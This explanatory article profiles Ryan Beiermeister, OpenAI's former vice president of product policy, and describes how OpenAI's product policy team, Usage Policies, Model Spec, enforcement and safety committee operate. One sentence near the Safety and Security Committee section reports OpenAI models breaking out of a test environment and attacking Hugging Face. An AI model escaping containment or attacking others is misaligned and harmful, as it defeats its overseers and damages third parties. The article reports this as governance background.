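# Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI's product policy team

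## Who is Ryan Beiermeister, and what job did she hold at OpenAI?

Ryan Beiermeister is an American technology executive. She led product policy as a vice president at OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, until the company fired her in early January 2026. Her team wrote the rules for what people may do with OpenAI's products. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced "adult mode", a ChatGPT setting that would have let verified adults have erotic text conversations, and Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed it. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI shelved adult mode in March 2026, and in July Beiermeister became a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm.

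Much of the public account of the dispute comes from one newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, which obtained a statement from Beiermeister and spoke to unnamed sources. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, published on the technology site Futurism, and TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* both retell the Journal's report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Her earlier career is easier to trace because some of the sources long predate the dispute.

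### Product policy and the terms that go with it

A product policy team decides what users may do with a company's products, such as whether a sixteen-year-old may use ChatGPT for a violent role-play, and advises the teams that build those products. Public policy staff deal with governments, for example by talking to state legislators who are drafting a bill about chatbots and children.

OpenAI's global affairs team, which is separate from the product policy team, handles state legislation. It is the "policy team" in the headline of Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Its new recruits included Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, who took charge of policy and partnerships across the Northeast of the United States. In the same month that OpenAI fired Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy,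 it announced a new vice president of *global* policy, Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to the governor of California. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) reported the appointment. O'Leary's job is a public-policy post, and the report does not present her as Beiermeister's successor.

In a job advertisement, *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*, OpenAI says the team "develops, implements, enforces, and communicates" the policies that govern use of the company's services. These services include ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, and the API, through which outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. The team therefore applies rules as well as drafting them, a wider remit than the word "policy" might suggest. This does not necessarily mean the team can block a product's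 release, which is a separate power from advising on the product or writing rules for its users.

The main published product of this work is the Usage Policies, OpenAI's rules on what people and developers may use its products for. The current version, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026. Among other things, it prohibits harassment, weapons development, real-money gambling, academic dishonesty, and building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. A long passage on users under 18 forbids using the services to sexualise children, expose minors to graphic sexual or violent content, or conduct sexual or violent role-play involving minors. OpenAI adds that the policies do not replace the law or a user's professional duties.

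A second document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI's models should behave, including what they should refuse, while the Usage Policies apply to users. A fraudster who asks ChatGPT for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice and sends it to a thousand strangers who owe nothing has broken the Usage Policies, but the model may have done nothing wrong, because the request looked ordinary. Conversely, a model that refuses a harmless medical question has behaved badly even though no user has broken a rule.

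Enforcement consists of automated detection, human review, refusals by the model, warnings and account bans. Under OpenAI's Usage Policies, people who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake. OpenAI also reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

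In February 2021, when the changelog for its Usage Policies begins, OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live. In October 2022 it told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, provided they complied with the policies. On 9 November 2022 it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would instead look for violations using automated and manual methods. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT to the public. Checking each use in advance would be unworkable with hundreds of millions of users, so a rule's practical effect now depends heavily on what the models refuse and what the monitoring catches.

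A safeguard is any technical or procedural measure meant to prevent a harm that a product could cause. The term overlaps with enforcement but is broader, because a safeguard can work before anybody has broken a rule. An important example in Beiermeister's story is age prediction, software that estimates from account signals and behaviour whether a user is under 18. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks ChatGPT for a sexual role-play. The Usage Policies prohibit it, the Model Spec covers how the model should answer, and enforcement might mean a refusal followed by a warning. But if the company allows the same role-play for adults, all of this depends on the software first identifying the user as under 18.

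### Houston and Northwestern

Beiermeister comes from Houston, Texas. She told the interviewer in Gourley's *The Titan Release of Palantir Gotham* that she is named after the baseball pitcher Nolan Ryan. She went to the Kinkaid School in Houston and then to Northwestern University, where she took a degree in political science. She graduated summa cum laude, according to her Founders Fund biography.

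At Northwestern she competed in policy debate. *Pointed Words*, Hargadon's profile of the university's team, describes pairs of students who spend a whole season on one resolution and must argue both for and against it. The 2011–12 resolution concerned American assistance to democracy in the countries of the Arab Spring, so the facts changed from week to week as students prepared. A tournament could include up to 13 two-hour debates in three days. Speeches are timed, so debaters talk fast to fit in more arguments, and outsiders can barely follow them.

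Hargadon reports that some critics of debate think people who can argue either side end up with no convictions of their own. Beiermeister's debate partner, Layne Kirshon, replied that debate moderates a person's beliefs without eroding them. Their coach, Daniel Fitzmier, emphasized learning to attack the argument rather than the opponent. Beiermeister said that apart from her parents, nobody had influenced her life more than Fitzmier, who had found in her a capacity for work she hadn't known she had.

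Beiermeister and Kirshon entered the 2012 National Debate Tournament, the college championship, with the best record in the country, which earned them the Rex Copeland trophy. They won all eight preliminary debates and lost only two of 24 judges' ballots, according to Northwestern University's *Second Place for Northwestern Debate Society* (2012). In the final they lost to Georgetown University by three ballots to two. Beiermeister was named Top Speaker, the leading individual award, for collecting more speaker points in the preliminary rounds than anyone else. "We were one ballot away from a perfect season," she told the student newspaper, The Daily Northwestern, in *NU debate team takes second at National Debate Tournament* (2012).

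Her professional biography still includes these results fourteen years later. Founders Fund calls her a champion debater from the top-ranked team in the country and the fourth woman since 1946 to win the individual award. Reports from 2012 confirm the ranking and the award, and The Daily Northwestern also counted her among the four women ever to have won it. Her pair came second in the championship itself, so "champion" is a slight overstatement.

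### Palantir

She went into the technology industry after Northwestern. According to a second biography, Slush's *Ryan Beiermeister*, written for a start-up conference in Helsinki where she is a 2026 speaker, she has spent fourteen years building products, so her career began in about 2012. She spent more than seven of those years at Palantir, according to Dataconomy, a technology news site. Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies. She started there as a deployment strategist, working with customers to fit the software to their problems, and also worked in product marketing. She then became product manager of Gotham, Palantir's flagship platform, and had run it for four years when Gourley interviewed her. The interview is undated, but she had been at the company for seven years, so it probably took place around 2019. She was a vice president by the time she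 left.

Gotham exists because large organisations keep information in many unconnected databases. A police force or an intelligence agency might hold travel records in one system, bank reports in another and case notes in a third. Gotham combines these and maps them onto what Palantir calls an ontology, a common model of the things the data describe. Analysts then work with people, places and objects instead of rows and columns. A page about one person can show the last suspicious payment or an unexplained trip abroad. Access controls determine which users can see which records, and audit functions let an organisation check how its staff have used the system.

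Titan, the release she was promoting in the interview, let users search outside databases without first copying the data into Gotham. It also added a module called Ava, which used artificial intelligence to look for connections across millions of data points and alert human analysts. Beiermeister said that nothing could replace human judgement and that such tools had to be transparent. She presented Ava as a way to spare analysts routine work, and said they then spent 80% of their hours searching for data and processing it by hand.

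Beiermeister said Gotham's customers included military and intelligence organisations engaged in counterterrorism, regulators investigating financial fraud, and charities that help the police find missing children. Palantir was also sending thousands of toughened laptops with the software to the US Army. After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, she said, Palantir engineers joined volunteers from the relief organisation Team Rubicon within 24 hours and combined maps, weather data and information about vulnerable residents to support the rescue of more than 70 people. She was describing her own product, and the interviewer did not press her on surveillance or on how agencies might misuse it. Her account is still good evidence of what her job was. She directed engineers and designers and decided what they should build next for Palantir's customers. That work included the rules on who could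 see what, but she did not describe policing customers as part of her job.

### Meta

She then worked as a product director at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to Dataconomy, she spent four years on the product team there. Slush lists her areas as election integrity, public health and youth safety. Founders Fund refers to "election integrity & social issue teams", probably a vaguer name for the same group of products. Election integrity is the industry's term for work against election interference and the deception of voters on a platform.

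Neither biography names a product she launched or a decision she made at Meta, so it is hard to judge how she used the position. Her work on youth safety did give her a background in keeping adult material away from teenagers, which was one of the issues in the adult-mode dispute. She had also approached the problem from the product side, where she was responsible for building things that work for a very large number of users, before she held a job with "policy" in the title.

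### Vice president of product policy

Ryan Beiermeister was VP of Product Policy at OpenAI. Slush, Landymore and TechSpot all list her in that post. Her manager and the size of her team are not public, so it is unclear how close she was to the people who decided on launches. Knowing this would help in judging how much weight her objections carried.

The biographies do not give the date she joined OpenAI either, but other dates narrow it down. She was still a student in spring 2012. If she then spent at least seven years at Palantir, followed by four at Meta, she could have joined OpenAI in mid-2023 at the earliest. She was certainly there by early 2025, when she started a programme for women at the company. Unless the published figures are badly rounded, she worked at OpenAI for roughly one to two and a half years.

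Beiermeister appears to have had at least one other experienced colleague working on product policy. In August 2025, the legal publication Lawfare released a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview with Brian Fuller, whom it introduced as a "product policy leader at OpenAI" (Frazier and Fuller, 2025). The episode covered how AI companies test their models against internal requirements and legal obligations, and the difficulty of designing policies for a technology that changes so fast.

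In her Founders Fund biography, Beiermeister is a vice president at OpenAI "leading AI safety work", while in her Slush biography she led "the policies and enforcement systems governing responsible AI use & safety". Landymore's headline, with its "top safety exec", is closer to the Founders Fund version. In its wide sense, "AI safety" covers anything that keeps an AI product from hurting people, including the work of a team that writes rules against fraud and child exploitation. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for technical research on whether advanced models will do what their developers intend and whether humans can keep control of them. A reader who uses the narrow sense would think Beiermeister headed a research programme.

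The conference's wording fits the other evidence better. OpenAI's advertisement for the cyber policy job lists safety and research, along with engineering, legal and several others, as teams that product policy staff work with. The advertisement dates from after she left, and OpenAI may have reorganised by then, but no account of her work describes her as running safety research. "Head of product policy" is the accurate short description. When she objected to adult mode, she was a senior official commenting on a matter within her own field, namely what users may do with ChatGPT and how the company would protect young users.

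In early 2025 she also started a peer-mentorship programme for women at OpenAI. People familiar with the programme told the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Landymore, that it connected women from different parts of the company and helped them meet in small groups to discuss career strategy. It is not known how many women took part or whether the programme continued after she left.

The programme has attracted attention because of the accusation that came later. Landymore calls it a "pertinent detail", mentions the Trump administration's pressure on companies over diversity schemes, and tells readers to read between the lines. This suggests a connection, but Landymore offers no evidence for one. A programme for women could conceivably have been the subject of a man's complaint, affected how colleagues saw such a complaint, or had nothing to do with it. The details of the complaint would settle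 the matter, but the published accounts contain only an allegation of sex discrimination against one male colleague.

### Founders Fund

On 13 July 2026, six months after OpenAI fired her, the venture capital firm Founders Fund announced that Beiermeister was joining as a partner, a role that involves choosing which young companies to invest in. At least two of the firm's other partners have ties to Palantir, her first employer. Peter Thiel co-founded both Palantir and Founders Fund, and Trae Stephens is a former Palantir employee.

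Three days later, the Brazilian news site Boa Informação carried the story in *Founders Fund nomeia o ex-líder da OpenAI Ryan Beiermeister* (2026). The article is rough, and it gives February as the month of her firing, while TechSpot, following the Wall Street Journal, gives January. It explains the joke in its headline about the fund not having hired her for her "mafia" skills. Beiermeister had appeared in a series of videos that Founders Fund produced around the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify the secret killers among them. Sam Altman also played. According to Boa Informação, at a tense point in the game she and Altman each declared that if one of them were eliminated, it would show that the other was the traitor. The article does not make clear when they filmed the episode, so the exchange is not evidence of how the two got on after January.

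Her stated interests as an investor match her career fairly closely. According to Slush, she backs early-stage companies in AI infrastructure, agentic systems (software that carries out tasks for users with little supervision), defence, energy and biotechnology. Defence was Gotham's main market. Energy and biotechnology are new to her, judging by her published career.

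## What does the product policy team do, and what can it decide?

The fullest public description of the team's work in Beiermeister's time comes from a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview with Brian Fuller, a product policy leader at OpenAI, recorded in late July 2025. Fuller says that product policy is part of OpenAI's strategy organisation and has two duties. It advises product teams on safety, preventing abuse (which the industry calls "integrity") and sometimes the law. It also owns the rules for users' behaviour, such as what people may ask ChatGPT.

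Neither duty includes the power to block a release. A policy manager who can advise may warn engineers that a feature is dangerous, but they can build it anyway. A manager who can also write rules can prohibit people from using the feature for fraud, but can't stop its release. The power to block would let the manager keep the feature from the public until somebody fixed the problem. When Frazier asked Fuller whether product policy was the group that everyone had to high-five in the hall before a release, Fuller described joint work across the company and never mentioned a final approval.

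### How a launch review works

According to Fuller, a review starts when a team has an idea for a product. The team sketches the features it expects, makes images of how the product might look, and passes these to his organisation. Product policy then brings in people from across the company for one or more long brainstorming sessions to try to think of everything that could go wrong. They put the risks into a large matrix and propose mitigations to eliminate or at least significantly reduce each one.

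Suppose another team wanted ChatGPT to message users each morning about whatever had worried them the night before. The product policy team might warn that a lonely teenager could come to depend on the messages, or that a parent could look at a locked phone and read a message about a pregnancy test. It could propose hiding the text on the lock screen and turning the feature off for everyone under 18.

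People across the company, including those building the product, must then agree to the proposals. Fuller said that a mitigation must fit the team's vision for the product and be feasible with the resources available. In the invented example, the engineers would probably accept hiding the text, which takes little work. They might resist the age limit if they had designed the feature with students in mind. Staff test the mitigations once they are in place. If a test fails, they roll back and try again.

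Fuller did not explain what happens when the two sides cannot agree. Small disagreements presumably end in compromise, but a policy manager might think that no available mitigation is good enough, or that the company should not build the product at all. Those objections would have to go to more senior people, whom Fuller did not identify, because the steps he described are all ways to make a planned product safer, and none is a decision about whether to go ahead.

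The review also considers business goals, which Fuller said vary by product. For ChatGPT, the long-term aim is for more people to use it and find it useful, while other products have shorter schedules and more concrete milestones. The team weighs these goals against privacy (how much data a product uses, and whether users understand how it is used) and against the strictness of monitoring and penalties. Fuller named the company's top-level business goals and the thinking of regulators and lawmakers as the two overarching influences. He said he reads political news compulsively and that colleagues send him developments from Washington and Brussels. A small group of outside policy advisers and red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) also gives advice.

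When he worked at Meta, sales staff used to ask him to remove posts that advertisers disliked. He gave the example of Procter & Gamble threatening to withdraw $50 million of advertising over criticism of its toothpaste. He told the sales staff that the rules did not depend on how much a client spent. So he accepts business goals as one influence on what a rule should be, but not as a reason to exempt a big customer from it.

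Some OpenAI projects also begin before the first step in Fuller's sequence. Discussing the GPT-5 launch in Product Growth's *OpenAI Head of Product (Integrity) on the Future of AI Agents*, Jake Brill, the company's head of integrity product, said that OpenAI often starts with a research breakthrough and then looks for a way to bring it to the public. In those cases, the capability exists before anyone sketches a product. Brill also described what the company calls iterative deployment, in which staff identify the risks they must address before launch, build monitoring for the rest, and respond quickly once they see how people misuse the product. So not every risk in Fuller's matrix needs a solution before launch. Somebody has to decide which ones can wait, and that decision may matter more than the wording of any rule.

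Fuller's description of the steps is probably accurate, because it is mundane and agrees with OpenAI's job advertisements. Still, he was speaking in public about his own employer, to a host who had been out for a beer with him. Lawfare also warns that software generated the transcript and that it may contain errors. For example, it has "seaburn" risks where the speakers mean CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

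Fuller's verdict on the process deserves less weight. He said he had never seen it fail to work as intended, but a review can follow every step correctly and still miss a harm that nobody thought to put in the matrix. He also said he had never seen anyone rig a test, which he explained a person would do by designing it to reach the desired conclusion rather than by falsifying the data. Earlier, Frazier had asked him who in product policy had "dropped the ball" on a model that OpenAI released and that turned out to flatter its users excessively. Fuller talked about why affirmation helps a conversation, praised the staff who fixed the problem and said the company would have to make "minor adjustments" as it went along. He did not say whether his team had reviewed the model.

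### The nudity rule that produced Barbie dolls

Fuller's best example of how policy goes wrong comes from his twelve years at Meta. In about 2023, when he was responsible for the policies governing all of Meta's AI models, colleagues asked him to write the rules for a new image generator. Meta already had detailed nudity rules for photographs uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, covering clothing, visible skin, camera position and pose. Fuller thought these were needlessly complicated, so for the generator he replaced them with a ban on genitals and, for women, visible nipples.

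Within a week, the generator was producing pictures of fully naked people who lacked the prohibited body parts. He said he had coached a model into making photorealistic Barbie dolls.

His rule would have worked fairly well on uploaded photographs, because a fully naked person photographed from the front has the body parts on the list. But as Fuller put it, AI models do not have to obey the laws of physics or human anatomy. An image generator can draw a naked body without those parts, which follows the rule exactly but defeats its purpose. A rule for a generator therefore has to describe the outcome the company wants to avoid, not just list its usual signs.

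Generated content also differs from uploaded content in a way Fuller did not spell out, because the company's own model makes the picture. A moderator judging an uploaded photograph decides whether to keep or remove something a user made, but a rule for generated content has to shape the model's behaviour before there is anything to moderate. The same difficulty arises with text. If a company banned a list of explicit words, a model could still describe the same sexual scene in euphemisms that readers would easily understand.

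Fuller concluded that writing policies for AI models is hard and that the people who write them need to work closely with people who understand the models. One of his last projects at Meta was a system in which he shared policymaking with Creighton Davis from the legal team and Chloé Bakalar, whom he placed in engineering. He said it produced far better results than he could have achieved alone. It also meant that the policy organisation no longer solely owned the policies.

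Meta's generator had no age gate at the time, so it could not apply different rules to adults and minors. Fuller thought it reasonable to keep nudity from young teenagers, but he said that adults should generally be able to view it, and that private companies perhaps should not censor legal content that adults like and that does not hurt them. He said this was his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. He made these remarks about two months before Altman announced adult mode, so others who worked in product policy may not have shared Beiermeister's opposition.

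### From a written rule to a banned account

A rule against planning violence, for example, has to pass through several teams before it affects anybody. Product policy writes the public version. In a job advertisement from Beiermeister's time, OpenAI made its product policy managers responsible for creating and updating external policies such as the Usage Policies. In another, it asked them for "implementation standards and enforcement protocols" that partner teams could use to build their systems. These are the internal version of the rule, which engineers and reviewers need in order to decide what counts as planning violence when the user says it is for a novel.

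Next, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company still wants them to answer neutral questions for historical or educational purposes, leaving out operational detail where necessary. For example, a model should explain how a bombing was investigated but not how to build the bomb. When the training works, the model refuses most people who test the rule, and OpenAI doesn't need to take further action.

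Automated systems then look for what the training missed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists four main kinds. Classifiers are programs that sort content into categories, such as likely threat or harmless. Reasoning models are language models that work through a case before answering. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and blocklists contain terms or items the company has already decided to block. OpenAI also accepts reports from users and outsiders.

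Automated detection on this scale produces many false alarms. If a hundred out of ten million conversations contain a real threat, a classifier that catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag 99 threats and about 100,000 harmless conversations. Making it less sensitive would spare many innocent users but miss more real threats. By setting the sensitivity, the company in effect decides how strict the rule is, whatever the published wording.

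Trained staff assess what the systems flag. According to OpenAI, they read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a warning sign without determining what the person intended. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or refer the case for closer investigation. If a violation warrants a ban, the company aims to revoke access at once, and may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people.

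Most penalties are milder. OpenAI says on a help page for individual users that it typically warns the person or blocks the model's response, and that it bans accounts for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances. It says on another help page that a warning does not by itself suspend an account, but that continued violations can lead to permanent closure. The company considers the law, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. It reverses the penalty if a user's appeal succeeds.

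Product policy also helps design this scale of penalties. *Product Policy Manager*, an OpenAI job advertisement from Beiermeister's time, is for a specialist in "penalty systems" to develop enforcement with the integrity and operations teams. The job included working out how penalties could be proportionate and educate users. OpenAI described the post as suited to an "early member" of the team, so product policy was probably still fairly new.

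OpenAI cannot apply some rules from the words of a request alone. In a 2026 job advertisement for a *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, it asks for people who consider "actor, environment, and trajectory" as well as the content of a prompt. A question about making a virus spread more easily is more worrying from an anonymous user who has spent a week asking about poisons than from a vaccine researcher at a known institute. The manager would help design trusted access, under which vetted users can do work that OpenAI restricts for others. Such rules, like age limits, are limited by how well OpenAI knows who is using the product.

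### Who else shares the work

Several other groups at OpenAI also help decide what its products do. The table lists the powers that public documents and testimony support. "None known" means that no public source shows the group has a formal power to block, although its objections may influence decisions in practice.

| Team or body | Main work | Advise | Write rules | Block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
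| Product policy | Advice to product teams; rules for users | Yes | Yes, for users | None known |
| Model policy | The Model Spec | Probably | Yes, for models | None known |
| Integrity | Detection and enforcement systems | Yes | Technical controls and readiness criteria | None known |
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Yes | None known | None known |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks | Yes | Helps apply risk thresholds | Not on its own |
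| Safety Advisory Group | Review of risks and mitigations | Yes, to leadership | Helps set thresholds | No; leadership decides |
| Legal | Advice on law and liability | Yes | Contributes | None known |
| Safety and Security Committee | Board-level oversight | Yes | Can require mitigations | Yes |

The integrity team is product policy's closest partner. OpenAI says in *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments* that integrity staff turn policy into product controls, review workflows, measurement systems and enforcement paths. They therefore build the systems for catching what product policy defines as a violation. This gives them considerable influence over a rule in practice, because a rule relies largely on voluntary compliance if nobody can detect violations.

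A separate group writes the rules for the models. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, listed OpenAI's safety teams when he testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he said that the model policy team develops the Model Spec and that the safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations. He also mentioned preparedness, alignment research and investigations teams. The published list omits product policy, but the report is only a paragraph long and he may have counted it under another heading. OpenAI's own labels vary. In a document for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said its "platform safety teams" define the Usage Policies, monitor use and take enforcement action. That term probably included product policy.

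The product policy team can, for example, write in the Usage Policies that adults may ask ChatGPT for erotic conversation and minors may not. Whether ChatGPT responds with such content, and how explicit its replies are, depends on the Model Spec and on training, which other people control.

Preparedness works with thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection, and it concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for instance, the company judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards for release. The Safety Advisory Group, which draws its members from several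 parts of the company, evaluates the risks and mitigations. But OpenAI describes its role as making recommendations to leadership, so executives still decide. (OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) records.)

Most of the subjects that product policy handles have no such threshold. A model that can find security flaws in well-protected systems triggers a written procedure, but none of the framework's categories covers a feature that might expose some fifteen-year-olds to sexual role-play or make some adults emotionally dependent on a chatbot. People who worry about such a feature have to persuade their colleagues case by case.

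Fuller mentions law only as something his team sometimes helps product teams with, and OpenAI's advertisements list the legal team as a partner. Any executive would find it hard to ignore a lawyer's warning that a product would break the law, so the legal team has more practical influence than its formal role suggests, though that influence is weaker when a product is lawful but unwise.

In its job advertisements, OpenAI comes closest to saying that product policy has a say over releases. For the cyber policy job, it wants someone to help turn risk into "launch decisions", and for the biosecurity job it refers to "launch recommendations". In an early 2026 advertisement for a child safety job, OpenAI describes policy frameworks that "govern" how it designs, launches and operates products, which taken literally would mean that a product that failed the child-safety standard could not launch.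 But the manager would also work with product, legal and other teams to "align" on launches, which suggests negotiation. Product policy's role in launches is probably best described as making recommendations.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is the only body with a documented power to stop a release. When the board created it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. That September it became an independent oversight committee without him, chaired by Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

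In October 2025 the committee's powers became part of OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware. OpenAI needed the two states' attorneys general not to object to its reorganisation into a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can require mitigations, including halting the release of a model or AI system, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests, whereas the product policy team routinely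 weighs business goals.

The committee has used its authority to request delays to model releases. Kolter testified under oath that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. He said nobody had pushed back. In November 2025, he had declined to say whether the committee had used this authority, when *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most* (O'Brien, 2025) quoted him on its ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

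It is less clear whether the committee has authority over a new setting in an existing product. O'Brien reports that Kolter said the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effects of AI models on people's mental health. On that reading, a feature for erotic conversation could easily come before it. But the agreements refer to releasing models and AI systems, and OpenAI can add a setting to ChatGPT without releasing a new model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders do not know what the committee's approval right covers. OpenAI does promise in the California agreement to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but this is a general duty of the company and is not assigned to the committee.

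The committee also depends on what the company tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known of earlier failures. The committee has since gained a specialist, Christiano, who says in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he hopes to provide it with expertise and assistance. Four or five part-time directors could not review every feature in ChatGPT, and would have to rely on others to tell them which ones needed attention. Since company leadership briefs the committee, an objection from the head of product policy would presumably reach it through the executives who wanted to launch the product, unless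 she approached a director herself.

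## Which rules did OpenAI set while she led the team?

Between January 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI revised its Usage Policies three times. It also published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and updated it repeatedly over the next nineteen months. Beiermeister certainly worked there during the later changes, but she may have joined after the earliest ones. Based on the known dates of her career, she could have started anytime between mid-2023 and early 2025.

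No source credits her personally with any of these rules, and no public comment she made about them while at the company has surfaced. The Usage Policies are the most likely to be her team's work, because product policy managers update them. The Model Spec belongs to the model policy team, and Altman and another OpenAI manager, Joanne Jang, publicly explained the main decisions about teenagers and images. As vice president of product policy, she probably advised on some of these, but nobody has described her advice.

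### The Usage Policies

Since February 2023, OpenAI had had a single set of rules for the content people generated and how they used it. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote the rules to be clearer and to give "more service-specific guidance". Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, describes the new rules as three lists. The first applied to everyone and mostly restated existing restrictions with added examples.

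The second list was for people building on OpenAI's models. They could not ask their users for sensitive identifiers, act on users' behalf without authorisation, misrepresent the purpose of a GPT (a customised chatbot), or build one aimed at children under 13. The third list covered the GPT Store, OpenAI's catalogue of these chatbots. It banned profanity in a GPT's name, graphic violence in its logo, and GPTs devoted to "fostering romantic companionship". Penalties ranged from a warning to exclusion from the store or from earning money through it.

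The revision of 29 January 2025 was apparently small. OpenAI's one-line changelog entry is about clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws" and doesn't mention sexual content or minors.

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the separate lists with one set of rules for all its products, so the same prohibitions applied to a student using ChatGPT and a company building an app through the API. The rules had four headings, covering people's safety, privacy, minors, and people's ability to make their own decisions. The text was public by 3 October. It mistakenly said OpenAI would hold people accountable for "appropriate use". By November, OpenAI had corrected this to "inappropriate use" and left the prohibitions unchanged.

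For adults, the October text forbids "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" but does not ban sexual material in general. A novelist who asks for an explicit scene between two consenting adults breaks none of its rules, although ChatGPT may still refuse to write it. The Usage Policies therefore already allowed adult mode, which Altman announced the same month, but there was an obstacle to it in the Model Spec.

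The rules on minors are much stricter. Nobody may use OpenAI's services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18, and eight specific prohibitions follow. They cover child sexual abuse material (whether or not AI generated any of it), grooming, exposing minors to graphic sexual content, "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", unhealthy dieting, shaming a young person's body, dangerous challenges, and access to age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* adds that developers' tools for minors may not allow users to create even "suggestive" content. Bai's summary of the 2024 lists mentions children only in the ban on GPTs for under-13s, so protection for teenagers had at least become much more explicit. The older universal list may have prohibited some of the same things in other words.

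The October text does not include the ban on romantic-companion GPTs. OpenAI may have loosened its rules, but it did not announce dropping the ban, and it could easily have moved its store rules to a separate document.

Another clause in the October text caused more confusion at the time. It prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The clause restricted what people could use ChatGPT for, but some lawyers read it as a description of what ChatGPT would do and celebrated the end of its legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) disputes their reading, calling the update more a change of wording and noting that ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request. OpenAI reworded the clause in November 2026 to cover people who build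 or offer such tools for others.

### Erotica in the Model Spec

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* was dated 8 May 2024. OpenAI intended it as guidance for the researchers and data labellers who produce training examples, and had not yet trained a model on it in that form. It contained a rule against "Not Safe For Work" content, which OpenAI defined as anything inappropriate in a professional conversation. This could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The model was still supposed to help with science and creative writing, as long as the result was safe for work. Developers and users could not override the rule.

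In a comment on the rule, OpenAI also said it was "exploring whether we can responsibly provide" such content, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown reported in the magazine Reason. This led to headlines about AI pornography, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Quartz: "We have no intention to create AI-generated pornography." But the spokesperson defended exploring conversations about sexuality in age-appropriate contexts. So OpenAI was discussing an adult setting, at least in outline, about seventeen months before Altman announced one.

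The next major version came on 12 February 2025. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company split the broad category of unsafe-for-work content into narrower rules and sorted what the model should not generate into three classes:

- Prohibited content, which the model must never produce under any circumstances. Sexual content involving minors is the only entry.
- Restricted content, such as instructions for weapons and sensitive personal data. The model may process such material if the user supplies it, for example by translating it, but may not add to it.
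- Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, which the model may produce in suitable contexts.

The rule on erotica lists scientific, historical, news and creative contexts as possible exceptions, but the creative exception doesn't cover every request for fiction. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model may decline, or may write about the sexual tension between the characters without explicit detail, but an explicit version is a violation. Refusing to explain what happens biologically during sex is also a violation, because the question is educational.

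OpenAI said again in February that it was exploring erotica and gore for adults, which it now called "grown-up mode", while still refusing to allow sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The news site TechYes reported that users and developers had asked for such a mode and that Altman had publicly agreed with them the previous December.

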